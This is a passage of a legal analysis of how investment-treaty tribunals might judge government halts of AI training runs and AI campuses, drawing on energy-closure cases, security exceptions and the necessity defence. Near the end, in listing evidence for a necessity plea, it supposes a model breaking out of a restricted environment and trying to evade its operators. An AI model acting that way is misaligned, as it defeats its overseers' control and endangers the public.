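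The lab's best reply is that it did not consent to arbitrary action by warning about a risk. Anthropic took a similar position on the US order of June 2026, when it objected to the process but not to the power itself. *Windstream* supports this reply. Canada argued that the company had always known about the regulatory risks and the gaps in the science, but the tribunal still found the years of limbo unfair.

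The warnings would help a government more against a claim that the halt was arbitrary. A regulator that could quote the lab's own safety report on the halted model would have good evidence of a genuine concern. General statements about superintelligence would be weaker evidence, because they do not show that this particular model was dangerous.

### A halt without a hearing

An authority that believes a model is about to cause serious harm can hardly be expected to wait for the developer's written comments, and EU law does not require it to. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

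A tribunal would probably judge a national order to close a campus in much the same way. In the hypothetical case, the first 90-day order would be fairly safe from a claim of unfair treatment even without a hearing. By the first renewal, the government would have had three months to hear from the fund and the lab, and it could not easily cite urgency as the reason it hadn't. If it had met local protesters in that time but not the owner, it would repeat what Peru did in *Bear Creek*.

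### A halt based on secret evidence

The government might refuse to say what it knows. It could have good reasons, for instance if the evidence came from an intelligence source or described a way around the model's safeguards that others could copy. But a developer that doesn't know the accusation cannot answer it or fix the problem.

European courts have looked for a compromise. In *ZZ* (2013), about a man the UK had refused to admit on security grounds, the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must at least tell the person the essence of the case against them. An investment tribunal would not have to follow the judgment but might well use the same idea. A government that gave the lab a summary and let an independent judge see the full file would be in a much better position than one that sent a letter without details, as the US government did in June 2026.

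Secrecy could also hurt the government in the arbitration. The company has to prove its case, but tribunals may draw adverse inferences if a state withholds documents. In *Windstream*, internal emails and briefings revealed the government's worries about electricity prices, but they also helped show that its scientific concern was genuine. A government that disclosed nothing would have trouble proving that its concern was genuine.

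### A halt that spares a domestic lab

Suppose the government stops the US lab's training run but lets a domestic lab with a comparable model continue. The US lab could claim discrimination under FET, and also a breach of national treatment, the promise to treat foreign investors no less favourably than local ones. To prove the second claim, it would have to show that it and the domestic lab were in "like circumstances" and that the state treated it worse. Not every treaty allows a national treatment claim. Many of China's older treaties don't promise national treatment, or promise only a weak form of it.

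The parties would mostly argue about whether the two labs are comparable. Windstream compared itself with TransCanada, a Canadian company whose gas-fired power plant Ontario had cancelled. Windstream said TransCanada had been reimbursed for its costs and given a new project. The tribunal rejected the comparison because the moratorium covered only offshore wind and had never applied to TransCanada. The United States argued in a submission for an even stricter test, under which the two investors must be alike "in all relevant respects but for nationality of ownership".

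Lightfoot and colleagues expect technology companies to struggle to show that they are comparable to a domestic competitor, because their products and business models differ so much. AI labs may find it easier than most. If the regulator had run the same safety tests on the foreign and domestic models and got similar results, its own records would support the comparison. The government would then need another reason for treating the labs differently, such as better security at the domestic lab or binding commitments that the foreign lab had refused to give.

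The US lab might not need to prove that the government intended to favour the domestic company. In *Windstream*, the United States and Canada argued that national treatment forbids only discrimination based on nationality, while the investor cited several tribunals that had not required proof of intent. Evidence of intent would still help the lab, as evidence of Canada's protectionist aim helped the investor in *S.D. Myers*.

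The Emirati fund does not train models, so a tribunal would probably compare it with the owner of the data centre where the domestic lab trains its models. If that owner was also foreign, the fund could not base a national treatment claim on that comparison. It could still argue that the government had treated the two sites differently without a good reason, or rely on the promise to treat it no worse than investors from third countries.

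## Claims over closed energy industries under the Energy Charter Treaty

European governments have closed or restricted several energy industries over the past 15 years, and foreign owners have often responded with treaty claims. Most of these claims rely on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments in Europe, Japan and much of the former Soviet Union. The treaty would not normally cover an AI lab, but it might cover the owner of a power plant that serves a data centre.

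The cases also show what happens when a state decides that a lawful industry has become too dangerous to continue. Germany paid the Swedish utility Vattenfall €1.4 billion under a settlement after closing its nuclear plants. None of the closure cases below has produced an award that still stands, so they are better evidence of how such disputes unfold than of what the law is.

### What counts as an energy investment

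Western governments negotiated the *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994) to protect companies investing in oil, gas and electricity in the former Soviet bloc. It contains much the same promises as a BIT and lets investors take states to arbitration. But it covers only investments "associated with an Economic Activity in the Energy Sector", which includes extracting, producing, storing, transporting and selling coal, oil, gas, uranium or electricity. Under an attached understanding, the treaty gives no right to engage in economic activities outside that sector.

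Training a model consumes electricity, and consumption is not on the treaty's list of energy activities. A lab would therefore normally have no claim under this treaty if a government stopped its training run. It might argue that its long-term contract to buy electricity is an energy investment. In *Amto v. Ukraine* (2008), the tribunal found that it had jurisdiction over a claim by the Latvian owner of a company that did electrical work at a nuclear plant, because that work was energy-related, though it dismissed all of the owner's claims on the merits. It also said that a contract with an energy producer is not enough if the subject of the contract has no functional relationship with the energy sector. The lab could reply that its contract is solely about electricity, but its loss would come from the stopped training, which has nothing to do with supplying energy.

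The owner of a power plant is in a much better position, because the understanding lists building and operating power stations among its examples. Some AI campuses now have their own gas turbines, because a grid connection can take years. If a separate company owns the turbines and sells the electricity to the campus, that company easily fits the definition. If the campus owner generates power only for its own use, a tribunal would have to decide whether the definition covers it. The definition mentions production without requiring a sale, which favours the owner.

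A power plant owner who qualified for protection could still lose the case. The government would argue that it closed only the data centre, not the power plant. If the plant has a grid connection, the owner could sell its electricity to someone else and would struggle to prove expropriation. The owner would have a stronger claim if the plant can supply only the data centre.

Nationality is a further obstacle. The United States, China and the United Arab Emirates never joined the treaty, so neither the US lab nor the Emirati fund in the hypothetical campus case could use it directly. Japan, Switzerland and Turkey are members, which gives Japanese energy companies a route that other Japanese investors lack. The fund could try to own its turbines through a Swiss company, but an empty holding company would be vulnerable to the treaty's denial-of-benefits clause. Switzerland invoked this clause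 in October 2025 against companies that Russian or Belarusian nationals own or control.

### Which states are still bound

Most of western Europe has left the treaty, largely because governments saw it as an obstacle to climate policy. The EU's own withdrawal took effect on 28 June 2025. In January 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to the 16 member states still in the treaty, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on 16 Member States to withdraw* (2026). Four of them have since given notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year after the notice is received. The table combines dates from the Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* page with a list in CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), a press release from a network of climate campaign groups.

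| Position at the end of October 2026 | EU members and the UK |
| --- | --- |
| Already out | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, the UK |
| Leaving in 2027 | Ireland (April), Romania (May), Bulgaria (August), Sweden (October) |
| No notice given | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Malta, Slovakia |

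A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty can still face claims, because a sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after the withdrawal takes effect. Britain left in April 2025, so foreign energy investments made there before then are protected until 2045.

The treaty's sunset clause does not protect investments made after a country's withdrawal takes effect, which matters for AI because so much of its infrastructure is new. Germany's withdrawal took effect in December 2023, so a Japanese company that built a gas plant for a German AI campus in 2026 would have no protection under the treaty. It could still gain protection by investing in Finland, or in Sweden if it invests before October 2027.

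Ireland has no bilateral investment treaties, so the Energy Charter Treaty is probably the only treaty that currently lets a foreign investor bring a claim against it. The Irish energy regulator's rules of December 2025 require new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. A Swiss or Japanese company that builds a plant for this purpose before Ireland leaves the treaty in April 2027 would keep the treaty's protection until 2047.

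The remaining members have also adopted a revised treaty, which limits indirect expropriation much as the newer Canadian and US treaties do. Slovakia and Croatia ratified the revision in 2026. Some other states apply it provisionally and some do not, an inconsistency that IISD's *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential* criticizes. The rules for a claim therefore depend on which two countries it involves.

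### Claims within the EU and against the EU

The Court of Justice ruled in *Komstroy* that investors from one EU member cannot use the treaty's arbitration clause against another. Because many tribunals ignored that ruling, member states wrote it into an agreement declaring that the clause does not apply between EU members and never has. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* lists the EU and 26 member states, all but Hungary, as signatories on 18 February 2026. By July only Germany and Sweden had ratified the agreement, so it was in force only between those two.

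A tribunal may find this agreement harder to dismiss than a judgment of the EU's court, because the states that made the offer are now jointly saying what it meant. Investors who have already filed will argue that states cannot change an offer after someone has accepted it. No tribunal's ruling on this is known yet.

The treaty is also unusual because the EU itself was a party, so an investor can name the EU as the respondent. EU law requires 44 oil and gas producers to help create storage for at least 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Affiliates Challenge EU Carbon-Storage Rule Under Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) reports that ExxonMobil affiliates are contesting this duty under the treaty, more than a year after the EU's exit took effect. *ExxonMobil tar strid mot EU:s koldioxidkrav* (Colliander, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times, reports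 that they have also asked for the duty to be suspended in the meantime. The filing is confidential. If the affiliates are companies from EU member states, the EU will object that they cannot sue it.

The treaty would allow few claims over an AI halt. If a future EU law let the Commission close computing sites, the Japanese owner of a power plant attached to one could bring a claim against the EU without having to argue that a member state was responsible for the Commission's decision. But the plant would have to date from before 28 June 2025.

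### German nuclear power after Fukushima

In late 2010 Germany extended the lives of its 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. Within four days the German government announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would stop for three months. That summer, parliament closed eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last of them in 2022.

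Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, held large stakes in two of the eight closed reactors, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. Both had been mostly offline since accidents in 2007. In 2012 Vattenfall filed an ICSID claim for about €4.7 billion. The tribunal rejected Germany's objection that EU law barred the case, but it never decided whether the closure had breached the treaty. In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities a total of €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall, which dropped its claim in return.

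The treaty's effect on the amount Germany paid is hard to determine. RWE, a German company that could not use the treaty against its own government, received €880 million in the same settlement. RWE and Vattenfall had also both gone to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose 2016 judgment made some compensation unavoidable.

The court upheld most of the phase-out. It held that parliament could respond to Fukushima without any new finding that German reactors were dangerous, and that the closure was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired anything for itself. But it required the state to make up for two losses. Some companies could no longer produce all of the fixed amount of electricity that an earlier law had allowed each plant, and companies had wasted money on upgrades in the months when the longer lifetimes were in force.

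The initial three-month stop resembles an emergency AI halt more closely than the permanent closure does. The state of Hesse ordered RWE to shut down its Biblis A reactor, and RWE challenged the order. In 2013 a court in Kassel ruled the order unlawful because the authority had not heard RWE first and the nuclear law's conditions for a shutdown were not met. Germany's Federal Administrative Court left that ruling in place, and RWE sued for €235 million in damages. In 2016 a court in Hanover dismissed a claim for about €380 million by E.ON, another utility, mainly because E.ON had not challenged its own shutdown orders at the time.

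The Biblis ruling applied German law. A treaty tribunal would probably excuse the lack of a hearing in the first days of an emergency, so a halt may be easier to challenge in national courts than in arbitration. E.ON's defeat suggests that a lab takes a risk if it waits for a treaty claim instead of contesting the order immediately.

### Dutch coal plants

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity. The oldest plants had to stop by the end of 2024 and the newest by the end of 2029. The German companies RWE and Uniper had each opened a large coal plant in the country a few years earlier, after the government encouraged them to build there. Both filed ICSID claims in 2021. RWE sought €1.4 billion, and Uniper reportedly sought up to €1 billion.

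Neither company received anything through arbitration. Uniper gave up its claim as a condition of its rescue by the German government during the 2022 energy crisis. RWE dropped its claim after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 against such claims within the EU.

The two companies had also sued in the Dutch courts, which gave the only judgment on the substance. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property, but held that they were owed no compensation. It reasoned that they should have expected limits on carbon emissions when they decided to build, and that the ten-year transition gave them time to earn back part of their money or convert to another fuel. A treaty tribunal could have disagreed, but it would have considered the same two points.

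### Offshore oil in Italy

Rockhopper, a small British oil company, wanted to develop the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy had restricted drilling near the coast in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted projects already seeking permits. Local opposition to Ombrina Mare continued, and in December 2015 parliament removed the exemption for projects within 12 nautical miles of the shore. The government then refused Rockhopper's application for a production licence.

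Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the sunset clause let Rockhopper file a claim in 2017. In August 2022 the tribunal found an unlawful expropriation and awarded €190 million plus interest. It reasoned that the company had earned a right to the licence before the ban by passing the environmental review.

In June 2025 an ICSID annulment committee set aside the whole award. It concluded that the tribunal had not been properly constituted because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings in Italy. Rockhopper may submit the dispute to a new tribunal, but Italy currently owes it nothing. In May 2026 CAN Europe still cited the €190 million as an example of the treaty's cost to governments, without mentioning the annulment.

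The award's reasoning may still persuade other arbitrators, but it would help an AI company only if the state had taken away a right the company had already earned. A lab could argue this, as Rockhopper did, if a government required developers to pass a safety review before a large training run and then banned the run after the lab had passed. Most labs training a model in Europe today have no comparable permit.

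### Gas and earthquakes in Groningen

The Groningen field in the northern Netherlands was one of the largest gas fields in the world. Shell and ExxonMobil ran it through a joint company, NAM. According to IISD's *Aftershock in Groningen* (2026), production from 1963 to 2022 earned the state €364 billion and the companies €65 billion. The extraction also caused more than 1,600 earthquakes, which damaged thousands of homes.

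After the strongest quake, in 2012, the government gradually cut production. In 2018 it agreed with the two companies to end production by 2030, and the companies gave up their claims to the remaining gas in exchange for a larger share of the revenue. A year later the government brought the closing date forward for safety reasons. The companies demanded up to €3 billion, including €1.8 billion for lost revenue, and the government offered around €300 million. The talks failed, and parliament made the closure permanent in 2024.

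A contract arbitration in the Netherlands covers the lost revenue, because the 2018 agreement has its own arbitration clause. IISD expects no final ruling there before 2028. ExxonMobil filed a separate treaty claim at ICSID in September 2024 through a Belgian subsidiary. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2026) shows that this claim concerns who pays for the damage, although it is often described as a claim over the closure. The Dutch state compensates residents and reinforces their houses, then bills NAM. By the time of the order, NAM had paid €3.96 billion under protest.

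ExxonMobil argues that these bills are arbitrary and opaque. It objects, for example, that the state presumes gas production caused the damage to every house within a very wide area, and says a scientific boundary would exclude more than 75% of the properties. The Netherlands disputes all of this. In February 2026 the tribunal decided to rule on liability before the amount, partly because the bills rest on hundreds of thousands of individual decisions. The tribunal has refused to stop the state from sending new bills. It also ordered the Netherlands to suspend a case in the Belgian courts that sought to block the arbitration.

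Shell followed with a broader claim on 23 December 2025. *Shell files new arbitration against the Netherlands over Groningen gas field closure*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against such claims, reports that Shell wants full compensation for both the closure and the costs. Shell's claim may be the greater threat to the Dutch government. ExxonMobil's subsidiary is Belgian, so the bar on claims within the EU applies to it, but Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022 and is now a purely British company. The Netherlands had already left the treaty when Shell filed, but the sunset clause still allows the claim.

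### Subsidy cuts in Spain

The largest group of cases under the treaty concerned cuts to renewable energy subsidies in Spain rather than a closure. In 2007 Spain promised generous fixed prices for renewable electricity, and investors built far more solar and wind farms than the government had expected. Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut the payments and then replaced the system. *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher, 2025) counts 50 claims by renewable energy investors against Spain. Spain has won some of them, but the others account for most of its €1.75 billion in unpaid awards.

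In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), one of the first cases that Spain lost, the tribunal reasoned that the treaty allows a state to change its laws, but not to change them fundamentally without regard to people who invested under the old ones. Many later tribunals followed this reasoning. A committee annulled the €128 million award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed a relationship with the investors' damages experts.

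Other countries have lost similar but smaller cases. *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case* (Micheletti, 2026) reports that ten solar investors won €42 million from Romania, and that the Commission opened an investigation in July 2026 into whether Romania may pay it.

The Spanish cases are a poor match for a safety halt because Spain had set out in law what it would pay, then cut the payments to save money. No European government has promised a lab a fixed return for training models. The cases would become relevant if a government attracted an AI campus with guaranteed power prices or tax breaks and then withdrew them along with the permission to operate.

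### A coal mine in Britain

In December 2022 the British government approved a new coal mine near Whitehaven in north-west England. Campaigners sued, and in September 2024 the High Court quashed the permission because the government had not properly considered the emissions from burning the coal. *ISDS vs. the Climate*, by Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, lists the claim that a Singaporean company, Woodhouse Investment, then filed at ICSID in 2025. Neither the amount claimed nor any decision is public.

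The claim rests on Britain's 1975 investment treaty with Singapore. That treaty covers investments of every kind, so the Energy Charter Treaty's limits do not apply. A US lab that had placed its British data centre under a genuine Singaporean holding company early enough could bring the same kind of claim. The case also shows that a government can face a claim over a halt it did not want. Ministers had approved the mine and a court stopped it, but international law treats a court's decision as an act of the state.

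### How far the comparison with AI goes

With both nuclear power and Groningen gas, the state had known about a risk for years and allowed the activity anyway, until an accident or a series of earthquakes changed what the public would accept. An AI halt could easily come about in the same way. A government that had welcomed a training campus might close it after a serious incident somewhere else. The German constitutional court's reasoning would support such a government, because the court let parliament act on an accident in Japan without new evidence about German reactors. But the failure of one model may be poor evidence about another company's model, unlike a reactor accident, which reveals something about reactors in general. A tribunal would probably expect the government to explain the connection.

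The energy companies also had older and clearer rights than most AI companies do. Germany's reactors had operating licences and fixed electricity allowances, so a court could identify exactly what the companies had lost. A lab usually needs no licence to train a model, so it is harder to argue that the state has taken back something it granted. The campus owner's position would be between these two, because it would have building and grid permits but no official permission for what runs on its chips.

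The Dutch government could also cite 1,600 recorded earthquakes as evidence, while a government facing a dangerous model might have only a few weeks of test results. Having so little evidence is less of a problem for a short stop than for a permanent closure.

The biggest difference is that the energy companies had notice. Dutch coal companies had 10 years, the owners of Germany's newest reactors had 11, and Groningen's output fell in stages. This time let the owners recover some of their costs, and the court in The Hague treated it as a reason they needed no compensation. An emergency halt gives no notice by definition. A government that later makes the halt permanent could still give some, for example by letting the campus run finished models or smaller training jobs for a few years. This would reduce the Emirati fund's losses and let the government show that it had gone no further than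 the danger required.

An AI halt could also lead to a dispute like the one over Groningen. If a model had caused damage before the authorities stopped it, the government might compensate the victims and bill the developer. The developer could then accept the halt but bring a treaty claim over the bill, as ExxonMobil has done. The claim would have a better chance if the government had billed the developer without checking whether the model caused the damage.

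## Security exceptions and the defence of necessity

A government that closes an AI campus in an emergency may owe no compensation if it can show that it was protecting its security. It has two possible defences under international law, a security exception in the treaty and the defence of necessity, and even tribunals have confused them.

Some investment treaties have an essential security clause, which permits measures to protect the state's vital security interests. If the clause covers a halt, the halt does not breach the treaty. Necessity is part of general international law, so a state can plead it even if the treaty has no security clause. The defence matters only once a tribunal has found a breach, and it excuses the state if breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, adds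 that the state owed the obligation must be in less danger than the state pleading necessity.

A government would nearly always prefer to rely on a clause. In Europe, whether it has one depends largely on the investor's nationality.

### Which treaties have a security clause

Among China's treaties with EU members, only Finland's has a security clause, according to Schreuer. It covers action that a state needs to take for its essential security during a war, an armed conflict or another "emergency in international relations". A model that could help amateurs make a pathogen might well create an emergency, but hardly one in international relations unless another state was involved. Every other EU member would need a different defence against a Chinese claimant. That includes Sweden and the Netherlands, which are both in dispute with Chinese technology companies.

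The US treaties with central and eastern European members do have such clauses. The United States signed its treaty with Czechoslovakia, which now binds Czechia and Slovakia, in 1991, a few weeks before its treaty with Argentina. The two treaties have almost identical clauses, which permit measures necessary for public order, international peace or the state's own essential security interests. The reference to public order would help a government, because a system that disrupted hospitals or payments could threaten public order even if nobody considered it a national security matter. Some later treaties, including Croatia's, leave out public order.

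CETA, the EU-Canada agreement, gives the state more discretion over a narrower range of subjects. A state may take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in connection with military supply, nuclear materials, or war and other emergencies in international relations. CETA also has a broader exception for public security and human life, which a state can use against a claim of discrimination but not against claims of unfair treatment or expropriation.

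| Treaty | What the security clause covers | Who judges what is necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China-Finland | War, armed conflict or another international emergency | The tribunal |
| US treaties of the 1990s | Essential security, international peace and, in some, public order | The tribunal, according to most decisions |
| CETA | Military supply, nuclear materials, war or another international emergency | The state, in good faith |
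| Energy Charter Treaty | Essential security and public order, but not as a defence to expropriation | The state, in good faith |

British investment treaties of the 1990s generally have no security exception, so if the UK closed an Emirati fund's campus, it would probably have to rely on the defence of necessity.

### Who decides what security requires

Under a self-judging clause, the state itself decides what its security requires. The usual sign is the phrase "it considers necessary", which appears in the US treaties with Uruguay (2005) and Rwanda (2008). The tribunal in *Devas v. India*, a case about a cancelled satellite contract, considered it well established that a clause without such explicit wording is not self-judging (PCA, *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits*, 2016).

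Even a self-judging clause leaves a tribunal something to review. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state using such a clause must still act in good faith. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel examined a trade rule structured much like CETA's clause. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, then let Russia judge what was necessary, provided that the measures were plausibly connected to the emergency. A CETA tribunal would probably do the same. It might accept a halt after a hostile government had stolen a model, but not one over an ordinary safety concern.

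If the clause is not self-judging, the tribunal decides whether it applies, but it may still defer heavily to the government. The Devas tribunal accepted that states deserve "a wide measure of deference" on national security. It said an investor faces a heavy burden of proof and would have to show, for example, bad faith, a lack of authority or a measure unrelated to essential security. Lightfoot and colleagues report that tribunals have generally read exception clauses narrowly, so a government can't count on that much deference.

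### Argentina's financial crisis

The two defences became difficult to separate in the claims over Argentina's financial crisis. Argentina had pegged the peso to the dollar and let privatised gas companies calculate their tariffs in dollars. In January 2002 it ended the peg, converted the tariffs into pesos and froze them. CMS and LG&E, two US companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses, challenged these measures under the same treaty, and Argentina relied on the treaty's security clause in both cases.

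The *CMS* tribunal ruled against Argentina in 2005 and awarded $133.2 million. It accepted that the economic crisis was severe, but found that Argentina had other options and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. A year later the *LG&E* tribunal considered the same events, including riots and the fall of several presidents, and excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. LG&E had to bear its losses from those 17 months, and later received $57.4 million for losses outside them.

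The *CMS* tribunal applied the strict conditions of necessity as if they were part of the treaty clause. In 2007 an ICSID annulment committee criticised this as an error of law. It explained that the clause comes first because, if the clause applies, the treaty's substantive obligations do not, and the state has no breach to excuse. But annulment committees cannot correct errors of law, so Argentina still owed the full $133.2 million.

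The tribunal in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) treated the security exception and the defence of necessity as separate. It borrowed a test from trade law and asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative that would have worked as well. Continental, a US insurer, had claimed about $112 million. The tribunal awarded it $2.8 million, for a debt restructuring that Argentina carried out well after the worst of the crisis.

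The annulment committee's reasoning in *CMS* has been influential, and the *Devas* tribunal relied on it. If Czechia or Romania halted a US lab's training run, it would therefore have a good argument that it need not meet the conditions of the necessity defence, though it would still have to show that the halt was necessary in the ordinary sense.

### India's cancelled satellite contract

In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to provide satellite spectrum to the start-up Devas for high-speed internet services. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*, Antrix ended the contract in February 2011 because India's Cabinet Committee on Security had decided that the country needed the spectrum. The committee mentioned the needs of the armed and paramilitary forces, but also those of the railways and other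 public services.

Devas's shareholders brought claims under different treaties. Three Mauritian companies used India's treaty with Mauritius, which lets a state take any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". The tribunal asked whether the cancellation served essential security interests, but not whether India had alternatives, because the clause does not contain the word "necessary".

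The majority accepted the military's needs as essential, but not those of the railways and other civilian users. It estimated that the military needs justified taking back 60% of the spectrum, for which India owed nothing. Taking the remaining 40% was an expropriation, and the compensation India owed was limited to 40% of the investment's value, as Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal* reports. The case record, *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd., Devas Employees Mauritius Private Limited*, lists a dissent by the arbitrator David Haigh.

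Deutsche Telekom, which owned about a fifth of Devas, brought its claim under India's treaty with Germany. The treaty's security clause covers restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests. In 2017 the tribunal rejected the defence completely because India had not shown that it needed to cancel the whole contract for military reasons.

*National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, cites the two cases as an example of tribunals reaching different conclusions. The treaties' wording explains some of the difference, but the tribunals also disagreed about what to do when a government has several motives. If a government closed the campus because of a dangerous model, but its cabinet papers also mentioned an electricity shortage and residents' protests, one tribunal might reduce the compensation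 and another might reject the defence altogether.

A 60/40 split would also be harder to apply to an AI campus. Spectrum can be divided between users, but it makes little sense to say that 60% of a building was closed for safety. A tribunal could perhaps divide the halt by time instead, and excuse the weeks when danger was the real reason for it.

The *Devas* tribunal added that a state cannot use a security clause to excuse earlier breaches. A government that treated the lab unfairly for months before discovering the danger could still owe compensation for those months.

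### Necessity and the Danube dams

A government without a security clause can plead necessity. The authoritative statement is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The state has to meet five conditions:

1. The halt protected an essential interest.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
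3. The halt was the only way to protect it.
4. The halt did not seriously impair an essential interest of the home state or of the international community.
5. The state did not contribute to the situation.

The conditions for necessity are settled law, but no tribunal is known to have applied them to AI. The most useful precedent is the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, and later abandoned some of it, because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. The Court rejected Hungary's plea of a "state of ecological necessity".

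The easiest condition of necessity to meet is that the state acted to protect an essential interest. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was one. The safety of the population also qualifies, so a government that feared a model could be used to make weapons or attack a power grid would probably meet this condition. A wish to stay ahead in AI would not be enough.

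**Grave and imminent peril** is much harder to establish. Hungary submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the Court found that the dangers were mostly long-term and uncertain. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that the environmental effects could not yet be evaluated. The Court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough. A distant danger can still count as imminent, but only if it is already clear that the harm is certain and inevitable.

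An AI halt to allow time for research would probably fail the necessity test. The *Windstream* tribunal accepted gaps in the science as a reason for a moratorium, but it was deciding whether the moratorium was unfair. A government pleading necessity has to prove that the danger exists, and admitting that it needs more research would count against it.

*Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy, 2022) examines why the Court avoided the precautionary principle in 1997, although the principle appeared in its later case law. A tribunal today might therefore be more sympathetic to a government acting on incomplete evidence, but it would still need to find a peril, because Article 25 requires one.

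The state does not have to prove what would have happened without the halt. By definition, the harm has not yet occurred, and some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence available at the time clearly established the danger. For an AI model, convincing evidence might include:

- repeated tests in which the model gave working help with a serious attack, confirmed by a second laboratory
- logs showing that it had broken out of a restricted environment, or that someone was already using it to cause harm
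- a written assessment from before the halt of how soon the harm could follow and why existing safeguards would not prevent it.

A forecast that advanced AI might one day escape human control would not be enough to justify a halt, even if the lab's own staff believed it. It would be more persuasive if tests showed that the particular model could evade its operators and was trying to.

The defence often fails on the requirement that the state's action be the only way to protect the interest. A state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Court noted that Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river to limit erosion, or purified the river water for Budapest.

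A government facing a dangerous model usually has several options. It could restrict who may use the model, require a new filter, cut the training site off from the internet, or stop one run and leave the rest of the campus open. For this reason, Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that necessity will be a reliable defence for technology regulation. In the US halt of June 2026, for example, Anthropic trained a filter against the technique that had worried the government, and Fable 5 was back within weeks. Even if a halt is the only option at first, alternatives may become available within weeks.

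Closing one campus may also fail to remove the danger. If the lab has copies of the model in other countries, the fund could argue that the closure protected nobody. The government would have a better answer if the danger came from an unfinished model that existed only on that campus.

The *Torrey Canyon* incident is a more encouraging precedent for governments. The oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and after other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn what remained. No state protested, and the International Law Commission discussed the incident as an example of necessity. An authority that first tried to contain an AI model and recorded why that failed would be in a similar position.

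The tribunal must judge the alternatives itself. In 2010 a committee partly annulled the award in *Enron v. Argentina*, in part because the tribunal had adopted an economist's view of Argentina's options without working out what "only way" meant in law. Arbitrators hearing an AI case would need expert evidence on whether a filter would have worked, but they could not leave the legal question to the expert.

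**Harm to other essential interests** will rarely be an obstacle to a necessity defence. A fund's loss of a €4 billion campus would not normally threaten an essential interest of the United Arab Emirates. Such harm could matter if hospitals or emergency services in other countries relied on the halted system and had no substitute.

**The state's own contribution** to an emergency could undermine a necessity defence by a government that has promoted AI. In the Danube case, the Court held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. Hungary had signed the treaty knowing about the environmental questions, and in 1989 it had asked to speed up the work three months before stopping it.

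The state's contribution to the emergency must be substantial. An investor could point to subsidies, cheap electricity or a minister's efforts to attract the campus, but general support for the AI industry probably would not be enough, because a tax break for data centres is only remotely connected to a dangerous capability in one model. The investor would have a stronger case if the government had paid for that model's training run, or had ignored warnings from its own safety institute and told the lab to go ahead.

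Tribunals also disagree about who has to prove whether the state contributed to the crisis. In *LG&E*, the tribunal expected the investors to show that Argentina had contributed, and they failed. Another tribunal could reasonably expect the state to prove every condition of necessity, since the state is pleading it.

### Whether the state must still pay

If an essential security clause applies, the state normally owes no compensation. The *Devas* tribunal had no doubt about this, even though the contract's cancellation was permanent. The *Eco Oro* majority held that Colombia's environmental exception did not remove the duty to compensate, but that exception was worded differently, so *Devas* is probably the better guide for security clauses. A government still could not be certain that every tribunal would agree.

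It is less clear whether a state must pay compensation when its necessity defence succeeds. Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss", without specifying when a state has to pay. The rationale is that a state should not always be able to protect itself at someone else's expense. Hungary conceded in the Danube case that it would have to compensate Czechoslovakia even if its defence succeeded. The *CMS* tribunal also thought that necessity would not remove the duty to pay, while the *LG&E* tribunal left the investors to bear the losses from the crisis period.

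The *CMS* view has some merit for an AI halt. The Emirati fund built the campus lawfully and did not train the model, so it is hard to see why it should bear the whole cost of protecting the public. If a tribunal ordered compensation under Article 27, it might award less than for an ordinary breach, because "material loss" is narrower than the usual concept of damage. The fund could probably recover wasted costs more easily than expected profits from future tenants.

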